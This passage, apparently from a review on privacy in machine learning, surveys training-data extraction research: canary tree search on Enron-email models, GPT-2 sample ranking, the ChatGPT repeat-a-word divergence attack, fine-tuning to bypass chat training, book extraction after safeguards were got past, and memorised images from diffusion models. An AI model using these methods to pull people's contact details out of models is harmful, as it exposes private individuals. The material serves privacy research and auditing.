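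Beam search can fail for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues let it keep 10,000 partial strings at a time, and it still rarely returned a fully memorised nine-digit canary, because the canary's opening digits often ranked too low to stay in the set. The tree search keeps unpromising openings on its list and returns to them if the alternatives turn out to be less likely.

For that canary, the tree search took about 100,000 queries, compared with a billion for scoring the full list. The reduction depends on how strongly the model has memorised the number. If all numbers were equally likely, the program would have to search nearly the entire tree. When a number is well memorised, its path has a high probability, so the program spends little time on other paths.

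The researchers also sped up the search by extending many partial numbers at once, which cut the running time by a factor of 50 to 500. This works because a graphics processor can evaluate thousands of partial numbers in the time it takes to evaluate one. With this change, the first complete number found may not be the one the model assigns the highest probability, so the program runs for as many steps again and returns the most probable number it has found.

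Carlini and colleagues then tested how high exposure has to be for the search to succeed. They planted a phrase of two random words in the financial news and trained models to the same accuracy with different numbers of copies of the phrase and different training settings. The search always recovered the phrase when its exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. A threshold is expected because the search returns the most likely candidate, so it finds the secret only when the secret ranks first, which is also when exposure reaches its maximum. The band between 31 and 33 probably comes from errors in the estimated exposure.

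### What an outsider would lack

The search needs the model's token probabilities, which most chatbot users never see. The researchers had also found the secrets in the emails beforehand, so they knew which mailboxes contained a number, what format it had and what text came before it. They could also recognise the right answer. An outsider can guess common formats and introductory phrases, but might search a model that has memorised no card number. The search would still return its most likely candidate, with nothing to mark it as false. Card numbers are slightly easier to check because the last digit, called the check digit, follows from the others by a fixed rule. A thief can use it to reject about nine in ten wrong candidates.

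Training one model per sender also made the attack easier, because anyone who recovered a number knew whose mailbox it came from. A company would be more likely to train a single model on everybody's mail, and that model might memorise only a few of the many numbers that occur once, as happened in the canary experiments.

### Blank email headers and GPT-J

Later experiments on the Enron emails dropped most of these advantages. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes a processed copy of the emails. They assumed an attacker who sees only generated text and isn't looking for anyone in particular.

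The simplest prompt was a blank email header, with lines such as "From:", "Sent:", "To:" and "Subject: FW:". GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, received 5,000 such prompts and generated up to 256 tokens after each one. On average over three runs, the output contained 374 distinct addresses from the Enron emails in GPT-J's training data. Prompts made from the opening words of real training emails produced only slightly more, 413. Blank headers probably work so well because they look much like the start of an email in the training data. Real openings produced more phone numbers, 180 per run compared with 76 from blank headers.

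GPT-J also produced thousands of addresses that merely looked real. An average run contained 4,963 distinct strings in the format of an email address, including the 374 verified ones (7.5 per cent). Makhlouf and colleagues verified addresses against a list of 86,689 that occur both in the original emails and in The Pile's copy, because processing had removed some addresses from the copy. Counting everything that looks like an address would have overstated the verified leak about thirteenfold. With a smaller model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, and prompts like "please send an email to", the overstatement would have been about sixtyfold, since only 27 of 1,632 strings were verified addresses.

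The verified count misses real addresses that the model picked up elsewhere in The Pile. It also includes correct guesses that the model built from a common name and the pattern first.last@enron.com. Such a guess exposes a real person's address, but it is poor evidence of memorisation. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) examines this problem for prompts that reveal part of the answer.

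Larger models leaked more addresses. Among the Pythia models, which share the same data and design, the blank header produced 6 verified addresses per run at 160 million parameters, 88 at 410 million and 263 at 1.4 billion. The share of address-like strings that were verified also rose with size, so writing more address-like strings doesn't fully explain the increase.

Most of the leaked addresses were not rare. Makhlouf and colleagues pooled 63 runs across all seven models and three prompt styles, and sorted the addresses by how often they occur in the training data. The models leaked 1,191 of the 4,422 addresses that occur at least 50 times, or about one in four, but only three of the 1,806 that occur once. An address in an email signature can easily occur 50 times, because every reply and forwarded message copies it. Phone numbers that occur once leaked more often than addresses that do,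 at 8 in 564 (1.4 per cent).

These odds are fairly reassuring for someone whose address appears once, but they apply to untargeted sampling. An attacker with access to token probabilities could search for one person's details, as Carlini and colleagues did, and might recover strings that never appeared in these 315,000 outputs.

### Reinforcement learning on harmless facts

A test of this kind measures a model at one point in its training, but developers often train the model further. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, August 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning can make a model generate Enron addresses even if the new training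 data contain no personal contact details.

The three starting models had already been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and refuse some of them. They were Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with 397 billion, and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion. The training set contained 1,052 short factual questions with answers from Wikipedia, many about obscure subjects. The model generated 16 answers to each question. An answer earned 1 point if it contained the correct text, 0.1 if it didn't, and 0 if it was empty.

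Before and after this training, Zhang and Mireshghallah asked the models for the email addresses of 200 people named in the Enron emails. They excluded any address that follows an obvious pattern based on the person's name, such as first.last or initial plus surname. They used five wordings of the request, sampled ten answers to each and accepted only exact matches. In a separate test, they asked the models to list any Enron addresses they knew, without supplying a name.

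| Model | Recovered by name, before (of 200) | Recovered by name, after (of 200) | Listed without a name, before | Listed without a name, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

Extraction rose in every model on both tests. Zhang and Mireshghallah emphasise that the absolute gain grew with model size. That holds for the requests by name, but in the other test the middle-sized model had the largest gain. The three models also come from different families and were trained on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence for an effect of size.

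One possible explanation is that the models had become more likely to invent addresses. To check this, the researchers made up 100 people and gave them Enron addresses that don't occur in the emails. The models produced none of these decoys. This control is imperfect because the decoys combined fragments of names with two-digit numbers, which made them almost impossible to guess. Some of the real addresses may have followed a naming pattern that the exclusion rules missed, and the decoys would not show whether training had made the models better at guessing such patterns. The lists that DeepSeek-V3.1 produced without being given a name are a stronger check. The share of listed addresses that were genuine stayed at 82 per cent, so the model wasn't producing more real addresses just by guessing more.

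Fewer refusals can't explain the whole effect either. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.78 per cent of the requests both before and after training, yet its recoveries more than doubled. In the two Qwen models, refusals fell by five to six percentage points, which may account for part of the gain. Qwen3-8B's scores on a 60-question general knowledge test showed no lasting decline, so a developer who monitored only general ability and refusals could easily have missed the rise in recoveries.

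The most likely explanation is that rewarding a model for recalling obscure facts makes other stored facts, including addresses, easier to retrieve. The study doesn't establish this, because it has no comparison run that rewards something else, such as solving equations. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers report each model's results from the stage of training where it revealed the most addresses, and choosing the peak after seeing the results tends to exaggerate a gain. They tested only one kind of personal data from one company.

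*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment with a better control for guessing. The researchers trained a GPT-2 model on Enron names and addresses and then on unrelated text, after which it could still supply 42 of 100 target addresses. They had the model generate guesses and fine-tuned it on the 50 to which it assigned the highest probability, which raised recovery to 63. When they applied the same changes to a matching model that had never seen the 100 targets, it got 13 right both before and after. Fine-tuning had therefore made the memorised addresses easier to recover without improving the model's guesses. The effect weakened sharply when names were paired with random addresses, so it may not extend to card numbers, which have no connection with the owner's name.

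Ordinary instruction tuning does not reliably stop a model from leaking memorised personal details. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned on the Enron emails and then instruction-tuned. Most of the personal details that could be extracted before instruction tuning could still be extracted afterwards.

### What a public corpus can and cannot show

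Apart from the Enron emails, Makhlouf and colleagues know of no public corpus that is both rich in real personal details and part of a known training set. Because the emails are public, researchers can check a generated address against the original, which they could not do with a company's private mail. The emails also contain the signatures, forwarded threads and uneven repetition of real correspondence, which planted canaries usually lack.

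The corpus has been public for so long, though, that its contents are no longer private in the way a company's mail is. This matters a great deal for Qwen and DeepSeek, but hardly at all for the 2019 experiment, where each small model was trained from scratch on only one mailbox. The developers of Qwen and DeepSeek may have collected the emails from several websites, along with articles and datasets that quote them, and outsiders cannot count the copies. An address that DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduces could have occurred hundreds of times in its training data. The 37 per cent recovery rate therefore can't be used to estimate the risk to a customer whose address appears in one confidential email.

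The public version also understates some dangers. Its curators have removed personal details at people's request, and *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* uses the edited version of May 2015, as do Zhang and Mireshghallah. Recent tests have mostly measured leaks of email addresses, which are plentiful and easy to verify. But an address can often be guessed from a name and does limited damage when it leaks. Card numbers are harder to guess and more harmful when leaked, and results for addresses don't show how often a large model would reveal card numbers.

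When researchers don't know how many copies of a string are in a model's training data, they can insert strings themselves. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) took unique email addresses from the Enron data, checked that the models they planned to fine-tune did not already produce them, and inserted each one exactly once into passages from Wikipedia. In 177 cases, an address could not be extracted just after the model had trained on it but could be extracted later, after the model had trained on similar addresses. When the researchers repeated the later training without the text that shared names with these addresses, all but 10 could no longer be extracted. A company that adds one customer's details to its training data can therefore make the address of another customer with a similar name extractable.

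## GPT-2 and ChatGPT: personal details from web-trained models

When researchers recovered card numbers from models of Enron mailboxes, they already knew which mailboxes held a number and what format it had. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web pages, without knowing what it might have stored. Nobody had planted anything in those pages. The researchers still recovered hundreds of passages word for word, some with people's names, phone numbers and home addresses.

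The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, going through the text about 12 times. Attacking this model did limited harm, since the model and the web pages were both public. But OpenAI had never released the dataset itself, so the researchers could not use it, even by accident, to design their attack. GPT-2's loss on its training data was only about 10 per cent lower than on unseen text, and the prevailing view was that a model with so little overfitting would copy almost nothing from its training data.

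### Generating samples and ranking them

The attacker first has the model generate many passages. A program then ranks them by signs of memorisation, so that a person has to check only those near the top. This ranking is a form of membership inference applied to the model's own output.

In their first attempt, Carlini and colleagues generated 200,000 passages of 256 tokens each from an empty prompt. They ranked them by perplexity, which expresses the model's average surprise per token:

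perplexity = 2^(log-perplexity / number of tokens)

If the model gives every token in a passage a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, whatever the length. Memorised text should have a low perplexity, and the top of the list did contain some, including the full MIT licence (a standard notice for free software) and the user guidelines of a streaming site, which turned up several hundred times. Such text is common on the web and reveals no personal information. Many other passages near the top were not memorised. They repeated a phrase such as "I love you", and by the tenth repetition a model can predict the next one without having trained on the passage.

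The researchers looked for passages that GPT-2 predicts better than it should by comparing its perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text is. The simplest such measure was the size of the passage after compression with zlib, a file-compression program that shortens text mainly by replacing repeated stretches with references to their earlier occurrences.

Two hypothetical passages of equal length each have a log-perplexity of 100 bits. One repeats a single sentence, and zlib compresses it to 400 bits. The other is a list of names and phone numbers, which zlib compresses only to 4,000 bits. Dividing log-perplexity by compressed size gives 0.25 for the repeated sentence and 0.025 for the list. The list's lower score suggests memorisation, because GPT-2 could hardly predict such irregular text so well otherwise.

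Carlini and colleagues also used two smaller versions of GPT-2, trained on the same data, in place of zlib. The smaller models also predict licences and repeated phrases well, so such passages no longer stand out. But they have less capacity to memorise rare strings, so a phone number that only the largest model predicts ranks at the top. Two further scores used the large model alone. One compared how well the model predicted each passage and a lower-case copy of it, since its prediction of memorised text often depends on the exact capitals. The other used the most predictable stretch of 50 tokens in each passage, to catch a memorised fragment inside ordinary text.

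The researchers also varied how they generated the samples. For a second set of 200,000, they started at a very high temperature and lowered it over the first 20 tokens. This made the openings more varied but still let the model continue a memorised text once it had started one. For a third set, they began each passage with five to ten tokens from web pages they had collected. The three sets and six scores made 18 combinations, and for each the researchers checked 100 passages from the top 1,000. They searched for the text online, and OpenAI compared all 1,800 candidates with the training data. The table shows how many of each 100 were memorised.

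| Score used for ranking | Empty prompt | High starting temperature | Web-text prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Comparison with the smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Comparison with the medium-sized GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Comparison with compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Comparison with a lower-case copy | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Most predictable 50 tokens | 33 | 28 | 58 |

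Carlini and colleagues found 604 unique memorised passages, about a third of the candidates. News, log files and licences made up much of the total. Names of individuals, not counting people in the news, appeared in 46 passages, and contact details appeared in 32, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. The researchers got that person's permission before printing a partly blacked-out version.

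Comparison with compressed size produced the most hits, but these tended to be headlines and licences, and only one was a long random string. Comparison with the smallest GPT-2 found 13 such strings, and comparison with the medium-sized version found 10. A tester worried about passwords or identity numbers would therefore do better to compare with a smaller model.

When the attacker knows how a passage begins, the choice of score matters much less. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training passages, generated 20 continuations of each and tried eleven scores for picking the right one. Most did about as well as plain likelihood, and the best were only slightly better. This is probably because all 20 candidates continue the same passage, so the scores don't have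 to rank unrelated kinds of text, such as software licences and phone numbers, against each other.

### k-eidetic memorisation

A licence that occurs on thousands of pages is no privacy problem, while a phone number on a single page may be a serious one. Carlini and colleagues captured this difference with the term k-eidetic memorisation, after eidetic memory, the ability to recall something after seeing it once. A string s is k-eidetic memorised if it meets two conditions. First, there must be a prompt after which the model produces s as its most likely continuation (in practice, the researchers accept any normal decoding rule). Second, s must occur in at most k examples of the training set X:

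|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

The smaller k is, the more likely the memorisation is to be unintended and harmful. A string that the model merely copies from its prompt would also meet the first condition, so the researchers used only short prompts.

One example is a UUID, a 128-bit identifier that software generates, usually at random, to label a file or a user. GPT-2 produced one that nobody could have guessed. It occurs in only one training document, so it is 1-eidetic memorised. GPT-2 also reproduced the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in only one training document.

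OpenAI treated each web page as one training example and removed duplicate pages, but a string found in only one document can still occur many times within it. Carlini and colleagues list nine random strings that each occur in just one document. The least repeated of them, 87 characters long, occurs ten times in its document, so GPT-2 was trained on it roughly 120 times over about 12 passes through the data. This is still a striking result for a string from a single page, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 memorised text it was trained on only once.

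### Model size, repetition and context

Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of repetition without planting any text in the training data. They used a document on Pastebin, a site for sharing plain text, that contained many links to Reddit discussions, some of them repeated hundreds of times. Each link included a random six-character code. The researchers gave GPT-2 the part that all the links share and sampled 10,000 continuations.

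The largest GPT-2 produced all ten of the listed links that occur at least 33 times, but not the two that occur 17 times or the one that occurs eight times. The medium-sized version produced four of the ten, and four more when the researchers supplied the six-character code and used a more thorough search. The smallest produced none without this help, and with it produced only the link that occurs 359 times. In this document, the largest model's threshold for producing a link lay between 17 and 33 occurrences, or very roughly 200 to 400 over all of training.

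Context also made a large difference. When Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with the first digits of pi and used greedy decoding, it continued correctly for 25 digits, but it continued for 799 when they put "pi is" before the same digits. None of the 273 passages from the web-text prompts came back reliably from the short prompt that had first produced it, but nearly all did when the researchers supplied all the text that had come before the memorised part. GPT-2 had therefore stored more than the 604 passages.

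By 2022, some of the same researchers had measured these three effects more systematically. According to Al Sahili and colleagues' summary of that work, memorisation increases with model size, the number of repetitions and context length. The growth is log-linear for size and repetition, so each doubling adds roughly the same amount.

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) used a program to search the Pile for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). They checked a sample of the results by hand and kept 483 genuine items. They then gave six Pythia models, all trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and used greedy decoding to test whether each model would complete the item exactly. The largest model reproduced 13.6 per cent of the items and the smallest 2.7 per cent.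 The counts below are calculated from the percentages the paper reports for each type of item.

| Parameters | Email addresses (of 214) | IP addresses (of 127) | Phone numbers (of 142) | All (of 483) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| 410 million | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 |
| 1 billion | 27 | 10 | 3 | 40 |
| 1.4 billion | 35 | 15 | 3 | 53 |
| 2.8 billion | 42 | 18 | 2 | 62 |
| 6.9 billion | 42 | 18 | 6 | 66 |

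The overall rise comes almost entirely from email and IP addresses, and it stops at 2.8 billion parameters. Phone numbers show no clear trend, and Subramani and colleagues suggest that they may be hard for models to memorise. However, with at most six successes in 142, the sample is too small to show whether this is true.

A larger test, however, found that bigger models do reproduce more phone numbers when given enough context, at least within one model family. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 phone numbers and 4,695 email addresses from web pages in the Pile, each with 200 tokens of preceding text. GPT-Neo 1.3B reproduced 4.6 per cent of the phone numbers and 5.7 per cent of the email addresses. GPT-Neo 2.7B reproduced 8.5 and 9.4 per cent, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters,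 reproduced 16.5 and 15.5 per cent.

Nazare and colleagues also found that when they paraphrased the context in English, the models reproduced only a quarter to a third as many email addresses and Twitter handles. An attacker who only roughly remembers a web page will therefore extract much less than one who has a copy.

As in the Enron tests, these percentages may include some correct guesses. Neither experiment included a comparison with similar items from outside the training data. The Wikipedia experiments described later allow this comparison.

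### The attack on ChatGPT

GPT-2 continues the text it is given. Chatbots also go through instruction tuning and further training for conversation, together called alignment. This seemed to have solved the problem of models leaking training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, with short random prompts like those that had worked on other models. Only 0.02 per cent of the 50 million tokens it generated belonged to a stretch of at least 50 tokens copied from the web. For a closely related OpenAI model without the conversational training, the share was 0.85 per cent, about 40 times as high.

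The researchers then got around the conversational training by giving ChatGPT a repetitive task with no natural end. It did the task for a while, then switched to unrelated text like that found on web pages. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was copied exactly from training data. With this method, the model produced copied text about 150 times as often as before.

Nasr and colleagues don't know exactly why this happened. They suspect that long repetition has the same effect as the marker that separates documents in the training data, which leads a model to ignore the earlier text and start a new one. They found signs of this inside LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta that also stops repeating, although it did not then produce training data.

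For about $200 in usage fees, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Over 93 per cent appeared only once in the output, which suggests that further queries would have recovered many more.

Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 outputs for phone numbers, addresses, birthdays, social media names and similar details, using fixed patterns and a language model. They then looked up each detail in a large collection of web text. By this test, 16.9 per cent of the outputs contained memorised personal information. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal information, 85.8 per cent had details that the lookup confirmed.

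The 16.9 per cent applies to output from the attack and does not measure the risk in an ordinary conversation. It also depends on how one counts. The conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 passages for the same $200, and phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs, or 9.5 per cent. This lower percentage covers only those two kinds of detail, and some of the numbers and addresses may be invented because the count relies on pattern matching alone, without the lookup.

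### Checking matches without the training data

OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues looked for ChatGPT's output in nine terabytes of public web text to tell copied text from invented text. They assembled the web text from four collections that developers use to train language models, including the Pile. To search it quickly, they built a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows. A program can then find any string by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie.

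The researchers counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 38 words, exactly matched text in the collection. To choose this length, they compared the collection with news articles written after it was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no chance overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

The nine-terabyte collection of text misses part of the web, so the automatic method undercounts memorised outputs. Nasr and colleagues searched for 494 outputs by hand with Google and found memorised text in 150, whereas the automatic method had found it in 70. The evidence is weaker for the personal details, which are much shorter than 50 tokens, so a made-up detail could match text in the collection by chance.

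Nasr and colleagues also used the recovered passages to test how well conversational training hides memorised text. They took the 1,000 longest passages and gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT's model completed only 3.5 per cent of them exactly, although it had produced all of them during the attack. The related model without conversational training completed 75 per cent. A company that had run this standard test only on the finished chatbot would have concluded that it memorised very little.

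### OpenAI's response and later production models

Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw in July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and published it on 28 November. Soon afterwards, ChatGPT began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms of service and content policy, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'*. In *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation*, the technology site Neowin reported receiving a warning that a similar request "may violate our content policy or terms of service", but it could find no explicit ban in the terms.

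Such a block stops one attack but leaves the memorised text in the model. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' blog post about their work, borrows the distinction between vulnerabilities and exploits from computer security. A vulnerability is an underlying flaw, here the memorised data together with the model's tendency to depart from its task. An exploit is a way to use that flaw, and blocking one is usually much easier than removing the vulnerability.

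The 2025 paper supports this view with a second attack that does not rely on repetition. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models on their own examples, and Nasr and colleagues used this service to train two models to continue text instead of conversing. This cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. The training raised the share of outputs containing memorised text from 0.3 to 24 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 1 to 20 per cent for GPT-4. Only three of these outputs from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4 contained a phone number or an email address. A model can thus reproduce a great deal of its training data but reveal few personal details, so the two rates need to be measured separately.

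The repetition attack did not transfer well to other models. It failed on GPT-4. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped repeating in 44 per cent of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35 per cent of the tokens in those outputs came from training data, and Nasr and colleagues traced those tokens to 23 documents.

Later production models have also reproduced long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation and, if that worked, kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers found a version of the instructions that got past the models' safeguards. The researchers measured the share of the book that each system reproduced in long, nearly exact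 stretches.

Researchers recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between systems, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. The method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, after the companies had had 90 days' notice.

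These results show that the safeguards of 2025 could fail, but they are weak evidence about personal details, because copies and quotations of a famous novel are all over the web, while a private person's phone number may appear on only one page. The companies have since released several newer models. Further training doesn't always make memorised details harder to extract, since reinforcement learning on harmless facts made three open models reveal more Enron addresses.

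### A tiny fraction of public data

One of two common objections to treating these attacks as a serious privacy problem is that they recovered almost nothing compared with the size of the training data. The researchers partly concede this. The GPT-2 team reported in a blog post that they had recovered about 600 examples out of several billion, and Nasr and colleagues estimate the verified share at 0.00001 per cent of the training data.

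This figure is tiny largely because Carlini and colleagues checked samples by hand. They examined only 1,800 of their 600,000 samples and confirmed that a third of those were memorised. When Nasr and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-2 with automatic checking, they generated a billion tokens and found 165,628 different memorised sequences of 50 tokens. They estimate that further sampling would bring the total to at least 692,000. Several of these sequences may come from the same document, so the number of affected pages is smaller, but still far above 604.

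Even large-scale sampling misses much of what a model has memorised. Nasr and colleagues generated several hundred billion tokens with GPT-J, but recovered only 35 per cent of a set of passages that the model was known to complete when given their true beginnings. They suggest that ChatGPT could have memorised hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text, but this is speculative because it assumes that ChatGPT's output would follow the same curve as GPT-J's.

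Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains 12.6 million occurrences of email addresses, and their largest model reproduced a fifth of those in the sample. If that rate held across the Pile, the model would reproduce about 2.5 million. This figure is rough because the sample was spread across different kinds of source and an address counts each time it occurs. It also applies only to an attacker who has the text before each address, and who may well have the address too.

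These untargeted attacks still pose little risk to any one individual, because the attacker can't choose the victim. In the Enron experiments, the models also leaked very few of the addresses that occurred only once. But models can also leak training data without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues found a memorised training example among 1,000 ordinary samples that OpenAI had published to demonstrate GPT-3. A rate of one in a thousand would be negligible for a single user, but not for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

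The other objection is that the details were already public. Nearly everything the researchers verified was public, since they verified it by finding it on the web. A search engine is usually a quicker and more reliable way to find a stranger's phone number than an extraction attack.

Carlini and colleagues judge such leaks by contextual integrity, the principle that information should be used only in ways that fit the setting where the person shared it. The person whose contact details GPT-2 reproduced had posted them for a software project. A chatbot that gives the same phone number to a user who asked about something else takes it out of that setting. The model can also attach true details to a false story. In one sample, GPT-2 wrote about a real murder and named as the killer someone who had died in an unrelated nightclub shooting.

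Taking down a web page, like deleting an email, does not remove the text from a model that has memorised it. Some of the passages that GPT-2 reproduced had already disappeared from their original pages, and the researchers could confirm them only from old copies that Google still held.

The objection is weakest for models trained on private data. Carlini and colleagues chose a public target to avoid doing harm, but the same two stages would work on a model trained on customers' emails, as long as the attacker could sample from it and obtain its token probabilities.

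## Stable Diffusion and other models that generate by removing noise

The models in the earlier cases all write one token after another, while image generators such as Stable Diffusion work by removing noise. Some researchers had proposed protecting privacy by publishing images from these generators in place of real pictures. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, showed that these models also memorise training images, and recovered photographs of identifiable people from them.

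### From noise to an image

A diffusion model is a network that removes noise from images. During training, a program mixes an image x with random noise ε:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

When a is close to 1 the image is almost clean, and when a is close to 0 it is almost all noise. The model predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the real noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes some of the noise the model predicts, and repeats this until a picture emerges. In a text-to-image model, a written prompt guides every step. Different starting noise normally leads to a different picture, even with the same prompt. But a model that has stored a training photograph can lower its loss by turning noisy versions back into that photograph, and it may then also produce the photograph from pure noise.

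### Copies from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 890 million parameters, and its developers trained it on 160 million captioned images from the web. Nasr and colleagues expected the model to memorise duplicated images most often, so they looked for those first. Comparing every pair of images pixel by pixel would have taken too long, so they used CLIP, a model that converts an image into a list of 512 numbers, and counted two images as near-duplicates if their lists were very similar. They used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images as prompts and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in total.

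The researchers next picked out likely copies without looking at the training data. If many of the 500 images for one prompt are nearly identical despite their different starting noise, the model is probably reproducing a stored image. The researchers flagged a prompt when at least ten of its images all closely matched one another. Simple pixel comparison also matched unrelated pictures that shared a grey background, so they divided each image into 16 tiles and judged similarity by the tile that differed most.

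Finally, they compared the flagged images with the originals. Their measure of distance between images a and b, each made up of d pixel values between 0 and 1, was

distance = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Identical images have a distance of 0, and saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. Nasr and colleagues counted a generated image as a copy if its distance from a training image was at most 0.15. They found 94 copies this way and 13 more by inspecting the 1,000 most suspicious images by eye, for a total of 107. Of the extracted images, 58 per cent mainly showed a recognisable person. The definition excludes new pictures of a real person. For example, Stable Diffusion can draw a recognisable Barack Obama that doesn't closely match any training photograph.

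The researchers repeated the procedure on Imagen, a text-to-image model with two billion parameters that was not publicly available. They used only the 1,000 most duplicated prompts and found 23 memorised images, a rate of 2.3 per cent of prompts, compared with 0.03 per cent for Stable Diffusion. The gap probably overstates the difference between the models, because many of the 350,000 Stable Diffusion prompts came from images with far fewer duplicates.

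### Duplicates and images that occur once

Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Repetition also makes language models more likely to memorise text. But the search for memorised images began with duplicated ones, so it provides little evidence about images that weren't duplicated.

To test images without duplicates, Nasr and colleagues looked for the most unusual ones, judged by their average distance from their 1,000 nearest neighbours as measured with CLIP. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images in its training data, each of which appeared there only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual. The researchers attribute the difference to Imagen's larger size and its longer training on a smaller dataset. The three cases prove that a model can reproduce an image without duplicates, though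 each image may have been used many times during training. They can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary images, because the researchers deliberately picked outliers.

For more controlled tests, the researchers trained smaller diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures. They generated about a million images, which included copies of 1,280 training pictures, or 2.5 per cent of the collection. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained again, the number fell only to 986, so duplication was not the main cause here. Membership inference identified far more training pictures than extraction did, finding over 70 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. The pictures that were easiest to identify looked very unlike the rest of the collection. In a separate test, the researchers used pictures of random noise as canaries,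 and some of these reached the maximum exposure after only two insertions.

Nasr and colleagues also compared diffusion models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN pairs a generator with a second network that is trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. The generator learns only from the second network's output and never receives a training picture as input, so one might expect it to memorise less. The researchers generated a million images with each model and extracted 301 and 232 training pictures from two published diffusion models, and between 49 and 150 from each of five GANs. The GAN that yielded 150 matched the best diffusion model on a standard measure of image quality, so better pictures don't fully explain the difference.

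GANs and diffusion models also tended to memorise the same pictures. One of the researchers' GANs shared 244 memorised pictures with their diffusion models, when chance alone would have produced about ten. Some pictures are evidently easier than others for both kinds of model to memorise.

### Medical scans

The web photographs were already public, but hospitals also hold private scans that could be used to train generators. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024; peer-reviewed version in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, August 2025), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues tested the case in which a hospital trains a generator on patients' scans and publishes synthetic scans instead. They trained diffusion models on heart CT scans, knee and brain MRI scans, and X-rays, with 242 to 10,000 scans per training set. The models took no prompts, and the researchers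 generated as many scans as each training set contained.

Their definition of a copy allows for rotation, flipping and slight changes in contrast. A separate network converted each scan into a short list of numbers, and the researchers measured similarity by the correlation between lists. A generated scan counted as a copy if its similarity to a training scan was above a threshold. To set the threshold, they paired each training scan with its most similar validation scan and chose the value that only 5 per cent of these pairs exceeded.

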